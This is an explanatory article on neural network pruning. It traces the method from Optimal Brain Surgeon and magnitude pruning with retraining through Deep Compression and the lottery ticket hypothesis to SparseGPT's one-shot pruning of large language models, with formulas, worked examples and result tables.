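In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) adapted Optimal Brain Surgeon to recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another. They pruned networks trained on eight tasks involving memory, timing and sequences, removing between 10% and 80% of the weights without retraining. The adapted method preserved an average of about 11 percentage points more of the original accuracy than magnitude pruning did. At 80%, both methods had fallen to chance or close to it.

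A third method, noise-prune, did better still. It keeps connections at random, favoring those that seem important, and strengthens the ones it keeps so that the expected strength of each connection stays the same. Senthil and Chaudhuri found that this strengthening was essential, and that adding random selection and strengthening to a rule based on weight size alone greatly improved it too. Their result supports compensating for deletions, but suggests that corrections much simpler than the 1992 formula can work.

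Optimal Brain Surgeon accounts for the effect of a deletion on the remaining weights, but it always deletes the single weight whose removal increases the error least, without considering which set of deletions would increase it least together. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) choose the whole set first, swapping weights in and out so that the effects of the deletions cancel as far as possible, and then adjust the remaining weights in one step. They report that their selection method beats others at high sparsity. They also suspect that judging weights one at a time explains why magnitude pruning has remained so competitive, despite old evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

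### Building the inverse one example at a time

The practical obstacle is the inverse Hessian. Inverting a table for $n$ weights directly takes work proportional to $n^3$. Hassibi and Stork found a cheaper route through the training examples. For a network with one output, let $X_k$ be the list of slopes of that output on example $k$, one for each weight. If the error is half the mean squared difference from the target over $P$ examples, then

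$$
H \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P} X_k X_k^{T}
$$

Each $X_k X_k^{T}$ is a table of the products of every pair of slopes. The exact Hessian has another term, which is multiplied by the network's remaining errors. Hassibi and Stork drop this term because the errors are small after training. They also leave it out late in pruning, when the errors have grown, because it would push the corrections towards fitting noise in the examples.

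A standard formula then gives the new inverse whenever one more example joins the sum:

$$
H_{m+1}^{-1} = H_m^{-1} - \frac{H_m^{-1}X_{m+1}X_{m+1}^{T}H_m^{-1}}{P + X_{m+1}^{T}H_m^{-1}X_{m+1}}
$$

Suppose there are two weights and a single example with slopes of 1 and 1, and the starting inverse has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator is 1 + 2 = 3, so the formula subtracts 1/3 from every entry, leaving 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 off it. Deleting either weight would now add half its value to the other, because the two affect the output in the same way on this example.

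In practice, the starting Hessian $H_0$ has a small number on its diagonal, between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$. Without this number, the Hessian would often have no inverse, because an unpruned network usually has combinations of weights that can change without affecting the error. It also discourages very large corrections, for which the quadratic approximation would be unreliable.

The procedure builds the inverse Hessian in one pass through the examples, but each example changes the whole table. For $P$ examples and $n$ weights, the work is proportional to $Pn^2$, and the procedure repeats it after every deletion. The smaller NETtalk has 5,546 weights, so its table has about 31 million entries. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Dong, Chen and Pan, 2017) gives the example of VGG-16, an image classifier with 133 million weights. Its table would have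 nearly 18 million billion entries and take up about 70 million gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

Hassibi and colleagues cut the computation tenfold by keeping only the five directions in which the error surface was flattest. But the pruned networks for the MONK's problems then kept 28, 27 and 11 weights instead of 14, 16 and 4, evidently because the discarded cross terms mattered. *Pruning of a Large Network by Optimal Brain Damage and Surgeon*, a 1995 paper on a network that finds protein-coding regions in DNA, needed approximations to run either method and found Optimal Brain Damage preferable because it removed more weights with less computation.

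Later researchers made the problem smaller by ignoring interactions between weights in distant parts of a network. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, kept only square blocks along the diagonal of the Hessian, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. Dong and colleagues pruned each layer separately, as SparseGPT does for language models. Some current methods use only part of the 1992 result. *SARATHI* (2026), which removes whole structures from language models, chooses what to remove by other means and uses the inverse Hessian only to correct the remaining weights.

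## How many weights can go if the network is retrained afterwards?

By 2015 the leading image classifiers had tens of millions of weights, far too many to compute the table of second derivatives that Optimal Brain Surgeon needs. Han and colleagues went back to the simplest rule, deleting the smallest weights, and then trained the networks further to recover the lost accuracy. They removed about nine in ten weights, and the networks classified images as accurately as before.

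### Train, prune, retrain

Han and colleagues used the first round of training to find out which connections matter, not to settle the weights' final values. Each layer's threshold for deletion is the standard deviation of its weights multiplied by a chosen factor. To choose the factors, they pruned one layer at a time and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. The first layer, which takes the image as input, was the most sensitive, so they gave it the lowest threshold.

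Retraining starts from the trained values of the surviving weights, which worked better than giving the pruned layers new random values. Han and colleagues argue that the layers of a trained network depend on one another in fragile ways, which gradient descent does not find again after some layers are reset. They also reduced dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Because a pruned layer has less capacity to overfit, they multiplied its dropout rate by the square root of the fraction of weights kept. A layer that kept 9% of its weights would go from a dropout rate of 50% to 15%.

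The two large test networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the network's first guess is wrong, and the top-5 error is the share for which its first five guesses are all wrong.

| Network | Weights, before and after | Top-1 error, before and after | Top-5 error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
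| AlexNet | 61 million, 6.7 million | 42.78%, 42.77% | 19.73%, 19.67% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million, 10.3 million | 31.50%, 31.34% | 11.32%, 10.88% |

Most of this reduction depended on retraining. Without it, AlexNet kept its accuracy with about half its weights removed, but accuracy was already falling by the time a third were left. One round of pruning and retraining removed 80% of the weights without loss of accuracy, a fivefold compression. Further rounds raised this to ninefold, and accuracy dropped sharply only at about tenfold.

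The three-weight example from the previous section shows why several rounds can help. The weights are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the first two do nearly the same job. Deleting the two smallest at once raises the error by about 2.1, and retraining the third weight cannot undo any of that increase. If we delete only the first weight and retrain, the second grows to 2.0, so we delete the third in the next round instead. The error then rises by only 0.24 in total.

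Before pruning, almost all the weights in AlexNet's first fully connected layer were between −0.015 and 0.015. Pruning removed the weights closest to zero, and during retraining the remaining weights spread out to between −0.025 and 0.025. Gradient descent adjusted them to compensate for the removed weights, as Optimal Brain Surgeon's correction does, but more slowly. Training AlexNet had taken 75 hours on one graphics card, and retraining it took 173 hours. Han and colleagues considered this acceptable because a network needs pruning only once, when it is ready for use.

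### Where the savings were

The savings were very uneven. A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights at many positions in the image, as the 1989 digit recogniser did, while a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output. VGG-16 has 13 layers of the first kind and three of the second:

| Part of VGG-16 | Weights before pruning | Weights kept | Share of the original arithmetic |
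|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 2,000 | 58% | 0.6% |
| All convolutional layers | 14 million | about a third | 99% |
| Largest fully connected layer | 103 million | 4% | 0.7% |
| All fully connected layers | 124 million | about 5% | 1% |

More than 90% of the deleted weights came from the three fully connected layers, which did about 1% of the arithmetic. The overall sparsity of 92.5% therefore mostly reflects the part of the network that was most wasteful before pruning. About two-thirds of the weights in the convolutional layers could be removed.

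In a much smaller network for reading handwritten digits, the first layer had a weight for every pixel. The weights left after pruning clustered on pixels in the middle of the image, where the digits are. Many of the deleted weights had taken their input from the margins.

Designers could also avoid the waste. By 2015 some networks, such as GoogLeNet, had replaced their large fully connected layers with simple averaging. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues gathered results from 81 papers for *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) and found that pruning helped inefficient designs most. A pruned network sometimes did better than the original, but rarely better than a network with a more efficient design.

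### Deep Compression

A pruned network still stores each surviving weight as a 32-bit number. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) added two more steps to shrink the file. It started with the pruned network and again stored the positions of the surviving weights as the gaps between them, using 4 bits per gap for AlexNet. If a gap is too long to encode, the format stores an extra zero within it to split it into shorter gaps.

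In the second step, a clustering algorithm groups weights with similar values within each layer, and every weight in a group takes the same value. The file then needs only a short list of shared values and, for each weight, the number of its group. For example, 16 weights of 32 bits each take 512 bits. With four shared values, the list takes 128 bits and the 16 group numbers take 2 bits each, for a total of 160 bits. Further training adjusts each shared value using the sum of the gradients of all the weights in its group. AlexNet needed 256 shared values in each convolutional layer but only 32 in each fully connected layer.

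The last step is Huffman coding, which gives shorter codes to common numbers and longer codes to rare ones. It loses no information and needs no training.

Pruning reduced AlexNet from 240 MB to 27 MB, not counting the space needed to store the positions of the remaining weights. Making those weights share values reduced the total to 8.9 MB, including positions, and Huffman coding reduced it to 6.9 MB, a 35-fold reduction overall. The top-1 error stayed at 42.78%. The same steps reduced VGG-16 from 552 MB to 11.3 MB.

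Pruning and sharing values partly save the same space, so pruning contributes less than the factor of nine it appears to in this order. When Han and colleagues tried the two steps separately, each could shrink AlexNet to about 8% of its size before accuracy fell significantly. Together they reached 3%, so adding pruning to a network that already had shared values saved a further factor of between two and three. One reason is that a pruned network, unlike a dense one, has to store the positions of its weights, which take up about half of the final file.

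Han and colleagues also timed the pruned layers, without the shared values. On a desktop graphics card, AlexNet's largest layer took 542 microseconds to process a single image before pruning and 135 after. When the card processed 64 images together, the layer took 20 microseconds per image before pruning and 95 after. Pruning therefore sped up the layer when it handled one image at a time, as it might in a phone or a car, but slowed it down when it handled many together, as it might on a server.

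### Recovering from the wrong choice

These results seem to contradict Hassibi and Stork, who had argued that magnitude pruning deletes the wrong weights and that retraining cannot make up for it, as in their XOR network. Size explains part of the difference, since the XOR network had only nine weights and AlexNet had 61 million. Hassibi and Stork were also warning especially about networks that had already lost many weights, and AlexNet's accuracy did collapse once about nine-tenths of its weights were gone.

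Damage before retraining can also be a poor guide to damage afterwards. In the three-weight example, magnitude pruning at first does more than three times as much damage as Optimal Brain Damage, but retraining repairs most of the damage from magnitude pruning and none from Optimal Brain Damage. Magnitude pruning, the cruder rule, ends up doing less damage, although in this case only by luck.

*Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) compared magnitude pruning on three image classifiers with scores that use the slope of the error, its curvature, or both, recalculated up to 140 times during pruning. The best of these scores gave a lower error than magnitude pruning immediately after the weights were removed, but that advantage did not necessarily last after retraining.

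Their experiments also suggest why magnitude is such a safe rule. The curvature scores approximate the error with a parabola, which is inaccurate for a change as large as deleting many weights at once. When Laurent and colleagues deleted all the weights in a single step using Optimal Brain Damage scores, the error diverged in all five runs. One remedy was to add a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ to each score, which discourages the deletion of large weights. If $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty outweighs the curvature and the ranking becomes that of magnitude pruning, which ignores the curvature estimate entirely.

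Han and colleagues showed that deleting the smallest weights in AlexNet was good enough when followed by long retraining. They did not try either of the older methods on AlexNet, so their results do not show that the smallest weights were the best ones to delete.

### Simple and elaborate methods

After 2015, researchers proposed dozens of more elaborate methods. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared magnitude pruning with two of them, variational dropout and $l_0$ regularisation, in more than 4,000 experiments. Variational dropout adds random noise to every weight during training, learns how much noise each weight can tolerate, and deletes those that tolerate the most. $l_0$ regularisation gives each weight a random gate and penalises the network for every open gate. The experiments used a gradual form of magnitude pruning, which removes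 weights during training and can restore them through later gradient updates.

On a translation network, the elaborate methods did best at low and medium sparsity, and magnitude pruning did best at high sparsity. In hundreds of attempts on the image classifier ResNet50, $l_0$ regularisation either removed no weights or reduced accuracy to chance. Variational dropout at first matched or beat magnitude pruning on this network, and had the clear advantage that it could vary the fraction of weights it removed from layer to layer. Magnitude pruning had been removing the same fraction from every layer, which left only 188 weights in the first layer at 98% sparsity.

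Gale and colleagues then left the first layer unpruned, pruned the last layer to only 80% sparsity, and trained for one and a half times as long. With these changes, magnitude pruning did better than variational dropout at all but the highest sparsities. At 80% sparsity, ResNet50 classified 76.52% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.69% for the dense network. The extra training makes the comparison slightly unequal, although variational dropout still used more computing resources. The study did not include Optimal Brain Damage or Optimal Brain Surgeon, so it doesn't show how they would have performed at this scale.

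Few other papers made such careful comparisons. Of the 81 papers that Blalock and colleagues examined, more than a quarter compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. Together, the papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most popular pairing, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. Blalock and colleagues point out that researchers had largely ignored the work of the early 1990s and kept reinventing parts of it. Magnitude pruning goes back to a 1989 paper by Janowsky.

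Retraining made pruning methods even harder to compare, because its settings affect the result so much. In published results for ResNet50, versions of magnitude pruning with different schedules and retraining varied nearly as much as entirely different methods did. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) later found that several papers had used badly chosen training settings, which further distorted their comparisons.

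Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks under controlled conditions. Scores that used magnitude alone generally beat scores that multiplied each weight by its gradient, and random deletion did worst, but the order sometimes changed with the network and the amount of pruning. The weights a network had before pruning also affected the results. When they trained two copies of the same design at different learning rates, ranking weights across the whole network was clearly better than ranking them layer by layer in one copy, but the choice made little difference in the other. Close to the point where a network breaks down, one method reached 88% accuracy with one random seed and 61% with another, a much larger gap than the improvements of less than one percentage point that many papers in the survey had claimed.

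### The lottery ticket experiment

If a network can do its job with a tenth of its weights, it would be cheaper to train the small network from the start. Earlier attempts had given poor accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it can work if the surviving weights start from the right values. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Give a network random initial weights and keep a copy of them.
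2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights, which yields a mask.
4. Return every surviving weight to its initial value, and train the sparse network from there.

Han and colleagues had skipped the last step and kept the trained values. Frankle and Carbin usually repeated the cycle, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time, so 15 rounds would leave 3.5% of the original weights. This procedure became known as iterative magnitude pruning.

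Frankle and Carbin first tried resetting the remaining weights to their original values on a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, the sparse network reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner than the dense one. Its accuracy was at least as good as the dense network's until only 3.6% of the weights remained. As a control, they kept the same mask but drew new random initial weights. At 21%, this network took 2.5 times as long to learn as the one with the original values and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the mask alone did not explain the result.

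Frankle and Carbin compared the successful sparse networks to winning lottery tickets. They hypothesized that a dense network with random weights contains a much smaller network that, trained alone from its initial values, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They also conjectured, without testing it, that ordinary training works by finding and training such a subnetwork, which would explain why large networks are easier to train. The winning weights moved further during training than the others did, so they had not simply started close to their final values.

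The experiment did not reduce the computation needed for training, because finding a ticket required training the dense network first, often 15 or more times in a row. It also covered only small images. On two deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin found tickets only after changing how the learning rate rose or fell during training.

Gale and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on ResNet50 or on their translation network. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, confirmed the failure on ResNet50. The pruned network reached 73.7% accuracy when reset to its initial weights, compared with 73.1% for a randomly pruned one and about 76% for the dense network. The researchers fixed this by resetting the weights to their values from a little later in training, which they call rewinding. An earlier version of their paper, *Stabilizing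 the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), reports that ResNet50 lost no accuracy at 80% sparsity when its weights were rewound to the sixth of 90 passes through the training data. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), others used rewinding to find tickets in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

To explain why rewinding helps, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights but with the examples in different orders, then blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If the blends work as well as the copies, both copies have ended up in the same valley of the error surface. The small digit network passed this test from its initial weights. For the larger networks, the blends did no better than random guessing unless the copies had shared some early training. At very high sparsity,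 pruned networks matched the dense one only if they started from a point at which they passed the test. A ticket in a large network therefore depends partly on early training as well as on lucky initial weights.

In the same study, the share of weights that could be removed depended heavily on the size of the original network. A version of VGG-16 with 14.7 million weights, trained on small images, could lose 83% of them at random and still train to full accuracy, while ResNet20, with 274,000 weights, could lose only about 20%. Removing the weights smallest in magnitude and rewinding the rest raised the limits to about 99% for VGG-16 and 87% for ResNet20. A high sparsity figure may therefore be due more to an oversized network than to a good pruning method.

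Later work narrowed the hypothesis further. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) showed that large networks can be reset to their initial weights if the training method is stable enough. But it also found evidence that the tickets retrain to the same regions of the error surface, and concluded that these tickets could not be found without training the dense network first. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) accepts that the phenomenon is widespread but calls finding tickets before training impractical, and quotes Frankle as saying, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". In language models that have already been trained, the winning subset may not be special. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many different random subsets of the weights are enough for further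 training by reinforcement learning, if they are large enough.

### What language models changed

All these methods are practical only for people who can retrain the network. Han and colleagues needed more than twice AlexNet's original training time to retrain it, and each attempt to find a lottery ticket meant training a network repeatedly. Few of the people who want to prune a language model with 175 billion weights could repeat its training even once, so they need a method that works in a single pass on a trained model.

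Deleting the smallest weights is not a safe rule without retraining. AlexNet kept its accuracy after losing half its weights this way, but OPT-175B did little better than random guessing after the same cut. When networks were retrained at length, the choice of which weights to delete had seemed almost unimportant. Once that retraining took too much computation, researchers went back to the second-derivative formulas of 1992.

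## How does SparseGPT prune a 175-billion-parameter model without retraining?

SparseGPT removes half or more of a language model's weights in a single pass and corrects the surviving weights with the update formula from Optimal Brain Surgeon. Frantar and Alistarh designed it for the largest open models of the time, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B. Magnitude pruning was the only one-shot method that was already easy to run at this scale.

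Magnitude pruning seriously damaged OPT-175B beyond 10% sparsity and BLOOM-176B beyond 30%. Greater size did not protect a model from this damage, since perplexity at 50% sparsity rose to 265 in OPT-2.7B and to about 43,000 in OPT-175B.

Not every language model collapses like this. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that at only 20% sparsity, magnitude pruning failed on OPT-13B and Pythia-12B, another open model, but not on the Llama models. In *AutoAssumption* (2026), the perplexity of the original Llama 7B rises from 5.68 to 17.26 at 50% sparsity, which is much worse but still far from random guessing.

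### The 1992 formulas return

Second-order pruning had begun to return in 2020, when Singh and Alistarh estimated the inverse Hessian of modern image classifiers from a few hundred averaged gradients. Without retraining, their method beat the best version of magnitude pruning on the small classifier ResNet20 by about 5 percentage points of accuracy at 70% sparsity and 10 at 80%. The Hessian's off-diagonal terms were essential. A version that kept only the diagonal, as Optimal Brain Damage does, did worse than magnitude pruning above 30% sparsity.

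Retraining removed most of the second-order method's advantage over magnitude pruning. After gradual pruning to 90% sparsity, ResNet50 classified 75.21% of the test images correctly with the second-order method and 75.15% with magnitude pruning. The second-order method was therefore most useful to people who could not retrain.

This method still needed too much memory for a model like OPT-175B. For ResNet50, Singh and Alistarh divided the Hessian into blocks covering 1,000 weights each. Blocks of that size for 175 billion weights would hold 175 trillion entries in total.

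Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022) made the problem smaller in *Optimal Brain Compression* by pruning each layer separately and judging the result by that layer's outputs. They tested the method on BERT, an early Transformer that answers questions about a passage, and scored its answers out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. The unpruned model scored 88.53. After pruning cut the arithmetic to a quarter, the model scored 82.10 with the new method and 9.23 with magnitude pruning.

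### One layer at a time

Layer-wise reconstruction starts from the inputs that reach a layer when the model reads the calibration text. These form a table $X$, with one row for each input channel and one column for each token. If $W$ is the layer's original table of weights and $\hat{W}$ the pruned one, the aim is to keep this error small:

$$
\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2
$$

The double bars mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding the squares. The error measures how much pruning changes the layer's outputs on the calibration text, and computing it doesn't require the correct answers to any task.

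Each row of $W$ produces one output, so the error is a sum of separate errors, one per row. If $\delta w$ is the list of changes to the weights in a row, that row contributes

$$
\lVert \delta w^{T}X \rVert^2 = \delta w^{T}\,(XX^{T})\,\delta w
$$

For each pair of inputs, the matrix $XX^T$ contains their product summed over all the tokens. The Hessian of the row's error is $2XX^T$. Frantar and Alistarh leave out the factor of 2, which affects neither the ranking of the weights nor the corrections.

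Optimal Brain Surgeon had to assume that training had reached a minimum and that the error was quadratic around it. Both are true of the layer error that SparseGPT uses. The dense weights give the minimum possible error, zero, and the error contains only squares and products of the weight changes. The 1992 formula therefore gives the exact increase in error from deleting a weight, however large, and the exact best correction for the rest of the row. The squashing functions that made the 1989 prediction inaccurate don't affect this error, because it is measured at the layer's output.

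Finding the best set of weights to delete is still too hard for a large layer, so Optimal Brain Compression deletes one weight at a time, always the one whose removal adds the least error to the layer's output. This gives good results but does not guarantee the best set.

### Why each row needs its own inverse

At the start, all the rows in a layer have the same Hessian because they receive the same inputs. OPT-175B has layers with about 12,000 inputs and 12,000 outputs, which gives each about 150 million weights. A Hessian covering every pair of weights in such a layer would have more than 20 quadrillion entries, whereas the shared Hessian, $XX^T$, has about 150 million.

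The difficulty starts when the rows lose different weights. Deleting a weight removes one row and one column from its Hessian, which is easy, but the method uses the inverse, and the inverse of the smaller table is not just the old inverse with a row and column crossed out. Frantar and colleagues give the correct rule for deleting weight $p$:

$$
H^{-1}_{\text{new}} = H^{-1} - \frac{1}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}\,H^{-1}_{:,p}\,H^{-1}_{p,:}
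$$

Here $H^{-1}_{:,p}$ and $H^{-1}_{p,:}$ are column $p$ and row $p$ of the old inverse. The subtraction sets every entry in that column and row to zero, so we can drop them.

The three-weight example from Optimal Brain Surgeon, where the first two weights do nearly the same job, shows how much this update matters. In the inverse Hessian, each of those two weights has a diagonal entry of 5.26, and the entry between them is −4.74. Removing the first weight reduces the second's diagonal entry to 5.26 − 4.74²/5.26, or about 1. Simply deleting the first row and column would leave it at 5.26, as if the first weight could still compensate for changes to the second.

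Applying the rule once to a row of $d$ weights takes work proportional to $d^2$. Pruning a large share of the row takes about $d^3$, and pruning a layer with $d$ rows takes about $d^4$. This was fast enough to prune ResNet50 in a little over an hour on one consumer graphics card. But for a layer with 12,000 inputs and outputs, $d^4$ is about $2 \times 10^{16}$.

### One sequence of inverses for every row

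SparseGPT gets rid of the separate inverses by handling the columns of the table in a fixed order, from left to right. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Compute $XX^T$ from the calibration text, add a small number to its diagonal so that it has a stable inverse, and invert it.
2. Choose which weights to delete in the next 128 columns.
3. Go through those columns one at a time. In each row that is to lose its weight in the current column, set the weight to zero and correct the weights to its right. In every other row, freeze the weight at its current value.
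4. Return to step 2 with the corrected weights, until no columns remain.

When SparseGPT reaches column 500, the first 499 weights in every row are either deleted or frozen. Only the weights from column 500 onwards can still change, whatever each row's mask, so all the rows can share one inverse Hessian. For the next column, the elimination rule gives the inverse for one fewer weight, which all the rows can share again.

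Computing all the inverses takes work proportional to $d^3$, and so does computing the corrections. The total is smaller than in the exact method by a factor of about $d$, which is roughly 12,000 in the largest OPT model. In practice, SparseGPT uses the Cholesky decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to compute the required parts of all these inverses in advance.

A frozen weight may differ from its original value, because deletions further left may have changed it many times before it was frozen. The corrections are the best possible ones for the weights that can still change, so the only loss comes from having fewer weights to adjust.

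### Choosing the mask

The weights that multiply outlier features, the few input channels with very large values, are worth keeping. Deleting half of every column would be the simplest way to reach 50% sparsity, but it would remove many of these weights.

Frantar and Alistarh therefore choose the mask for 128 columns together. They score each weight $w$ in the block as $w^2$ divided by its diagonal entry in the shared inverses, and delete the half with the lowest scores. One column can then lose most of its weights while another loses few. All weights in a column share the same diagonal entry, so within a column they are ranked by magnitude alone.

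Larger blocks allow more freedom in choosing which weights to prune, but SparseGPT then sets more of the mask before its corrections take effect. In tests on OPT-2.7B, blocks of around a hundred to a few hundred columns did significantly better than blocks of one column or more than 4,000.

The 2:4 pattern needs only a small change. SparseGPT takes four columns at a time and deletes the two cheapest weights in each row.

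### The price of a fixed order

In the three-weight row, deleting the second weight adds 0.115 to the error if the other weights can all adjust, because the first weight compensates by rising from 1.0 to 1.99. But SparseGPT reaches the first weight before the second. If it has kept and frozen the first weight, only the third can still change, and its input is unrelated to the second's, so changing it doesn't help. Deleting the second weight then adds 0.605 to the error, the same as with no correction.

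The scores, which take this into account, are 0.095, 0.605 and 0.144 from left to right. If SparseGPT has to prune one weight, it therefore deletes the first, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. The fixed order does more harm in a real layer, where SparseGPT may have to prune half the weights in the last few columns and few weights are left to compensate.

To measure the extra error from SparseGPT's approximation, Frantar and Alistarh compared it with an exact correction for the same masks in the first half of OPT-2.7B. SparseGPT's layer errors were about 20% higher on average, apart from some outliers among the early attention layers. In the layers with the most inputs, the difference was close to 10%.

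*ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026) reduces this loss by changing the pruning order. In one attention layer of Llama 2 7B, Su and Wang noticed that the error jumped late in the pass, when SparseGPT reached a block with many large weights. They tried moving that block and found that the earlier SparseGPT pruned it, the lower the final error was. ROSE therefore estimates how much error pruning will cause in each column and block, then puts those with the highest estimates first, while many weights can still be adjusted. It reorders only layers in which the estimates differ widely between blocks, and restores the original order afterwards.

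This is the reverse of Optimal Brain Surgeon, which uses the order to select the weights to delete and always starts with the one whose removal is estimated to increase the error least. ROSE starts with a rough estimate of which weights will be deleted, and uses the order to determine how much the remaining weights can compensate for each deletion.

At 70% sparsity, ROSE reduced the error in another attention layer by 18%, but perplexity fell much less, from 27.68 to 26.38 in Llama 2 7B and from 9.34 to 9.29 in Llama 2 70B. In Llama 3 8B at 60% sparsity, perplexity rose slightly, from 15.23 to 15.50. The left-to-right order is therefore a fairly small weakness, and correcting it adds less than half a minute to a pass of about five minutes on Llama 2 7B.

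### When a good layer makes a poor model

A larger weakness may be that SparseGPT tries to preserve each layer's output, while users care about the model's predictions. Preserving layer outputs more closely does not always improve those predictions. *S$^3$* (2026) tested another second-order method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 2:4 sparsity. The method had a lower error than SparseGPT in 178 of the 196 layers, measured separately, but its perplexity was higher (154.2, compared with 126.2 for SparseGPT) because errors built up in the later layers. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the same method had both lower layer errors and lower perplexity than SparseGPT.

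Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, compared two ways of adjusting the surviving weights after pruning. The first matches the original output of each weight matrix separately, and the second matches that of a whole Transformer block, which contains several matrices and the nonlinear steps between them. For OPT-6.7B with 2:4 sparsity, perplexity was 14.25 with the first method and 12.70 with the second. Matching a whole block lets one matrix compensate for damage in another, which is impossible when each must reproduce its own original output. The difference shrank in larger models and became negligible at 72 billion weights.

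A pruning method can also estimate how each deletion affects the training loss, the model's overall error, as the methods of 1989 and 1992 did. Afriat, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *MOONSHOT*, tried this with two pruning methods on Llama 3.2 1B at 50% sparsity. SparseGPT did better with its usual layer error, reaching a perplexity of 27.15, compared with 29.14 using the training loss. Wanda, a simpler method that makes no corrections, did better with the training loss, at 30.48 compared with 35.71. The training loss is closer to what users care about, but its curvature is much harder to estimate and, unlike the layer error, it isn't exactly quadratic. Combining the two targets cut SparseGPT's perplexity by more than 20% in some settings.

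*The Sparsity Whisperer* keeps SparseGPT's procedure but, in two groups of layers, builds most of the Hessian from the differences between pairs of inputs, so that inputs that led to different outputs before pruning still do afterwards. On the Llama 2 models, this gave lower perplexity than SparseGPT at every sparsity tested from 50% to 75%, and the gains were largest at the highest sparsities.

### Results on OPT and BLOOM

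Frantar and Alistarh pruned each of the two largest models in about four hours on one 80 GB graphics card. Neither model fits on such a card, so SparseGPT processes the layers one at a time. The calibration passages included no examples from the test tasks. Five runs on OPT-2.7B with different random calibration passages gave an average perplexity of 13.52, with a standard deviation of only 0.075.

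They pruned every linear layer to the same sparsity but left alone the tables that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers into predictions at the end. These were the perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| OPT model | Dense | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion weights | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 | 17.18 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 | 14.20 |
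| 13 billion | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 | 12.96 |
| 30 billion | 9.56 | 168 | 9.79 | 10.90 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 | 10.09 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | 8.74 |

Removing half of OPT-175B's weights lowered its perplexity on one text dataset but raised it very slightly on two others, from 12.01 to 12.37 on newspaper text and from 10.13 to 10.36 on web text. Removing 60% of the weights with SparseGPT raised perplexity only about as much as removing 10% with magnitude pruning.

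The corrections account for only part of SparseGPT's advantage. An earlier method, AdaPrune, deletes the smallest weights in each layer and then trains the rest to reproduce the layer's old output. On OPT-1.3B at 50% sparsity, AdaPrune reached a perplexity of 32.52, compared with about 17,000 for magnitude pruning alone and 17.46 for SparseGPT. Correcting the surviving weights therefore prevented most of the damage, and SparseGPT's better corrections and choice of which weights to delete removed most of what remained. AdaPrune also took 4.3 hours on this small model, and Frantar and Alistarh estimated that it would need several weeks for one with 175 billion weights.

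The dense OPT-175B averaged 70.29% on five tasks given without examples. It averaged 70.52% after SparseGPT removed half its weights, 69.11% with the 2:4 pattern and 31.10% after magnitude pruning. With the 2:4 pattern, a gain of more than five points on one passage-completion task partly offset losses elsewhere. The average on the other four tasks fell by 2.8 points, including a drop from 43.94% to 39.25% on the harder set of science questions. At 50% sparsity without the pattern, the average on those four tasks fell by only 0.4 points.

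Later layers were more sensitive to pruning than earlier ones. When Frantar and Alistarh applied the 2:4 pattern to two-thirds of the layers in OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, accuracy was highest with the last third left dense. Pruning only the first half of OPT-175B gave a perplexity of 8.22, compared with 8.74 for pruning every layer. Since SparseGPT works from the first layer to the last, a single pass can produce a range of models, each with a different number of pruned early layers followed by the original later ones.

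SparseGPT can also round the surviving weights as it prunes, correcting for the errors from both steps together. A model that keeps half its weights at 4 bits each and uses one bit per position to mark the zeros takes the same space as a dense model with 3-bit weights. For OPT-175B, the sparse version had a perplexity of 8.29 and the dense 3-bit version 8.68.

### Are larger models easier to prune?

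Removing half the weights raises perplexity by about one point in the OPT model with 2.7 billion weights, but by almost nothing in the one with 66 billion. Frantar and Alistarh concluded that larger models are easier to prune, and suggested that this is because they have more weights than they need. If so, the result might depend on how much text a model was trained on. Meta trained OPT on a few hundred billion tokens. According to *GPTailor* (2025), Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, seven times as many as Llama 2.

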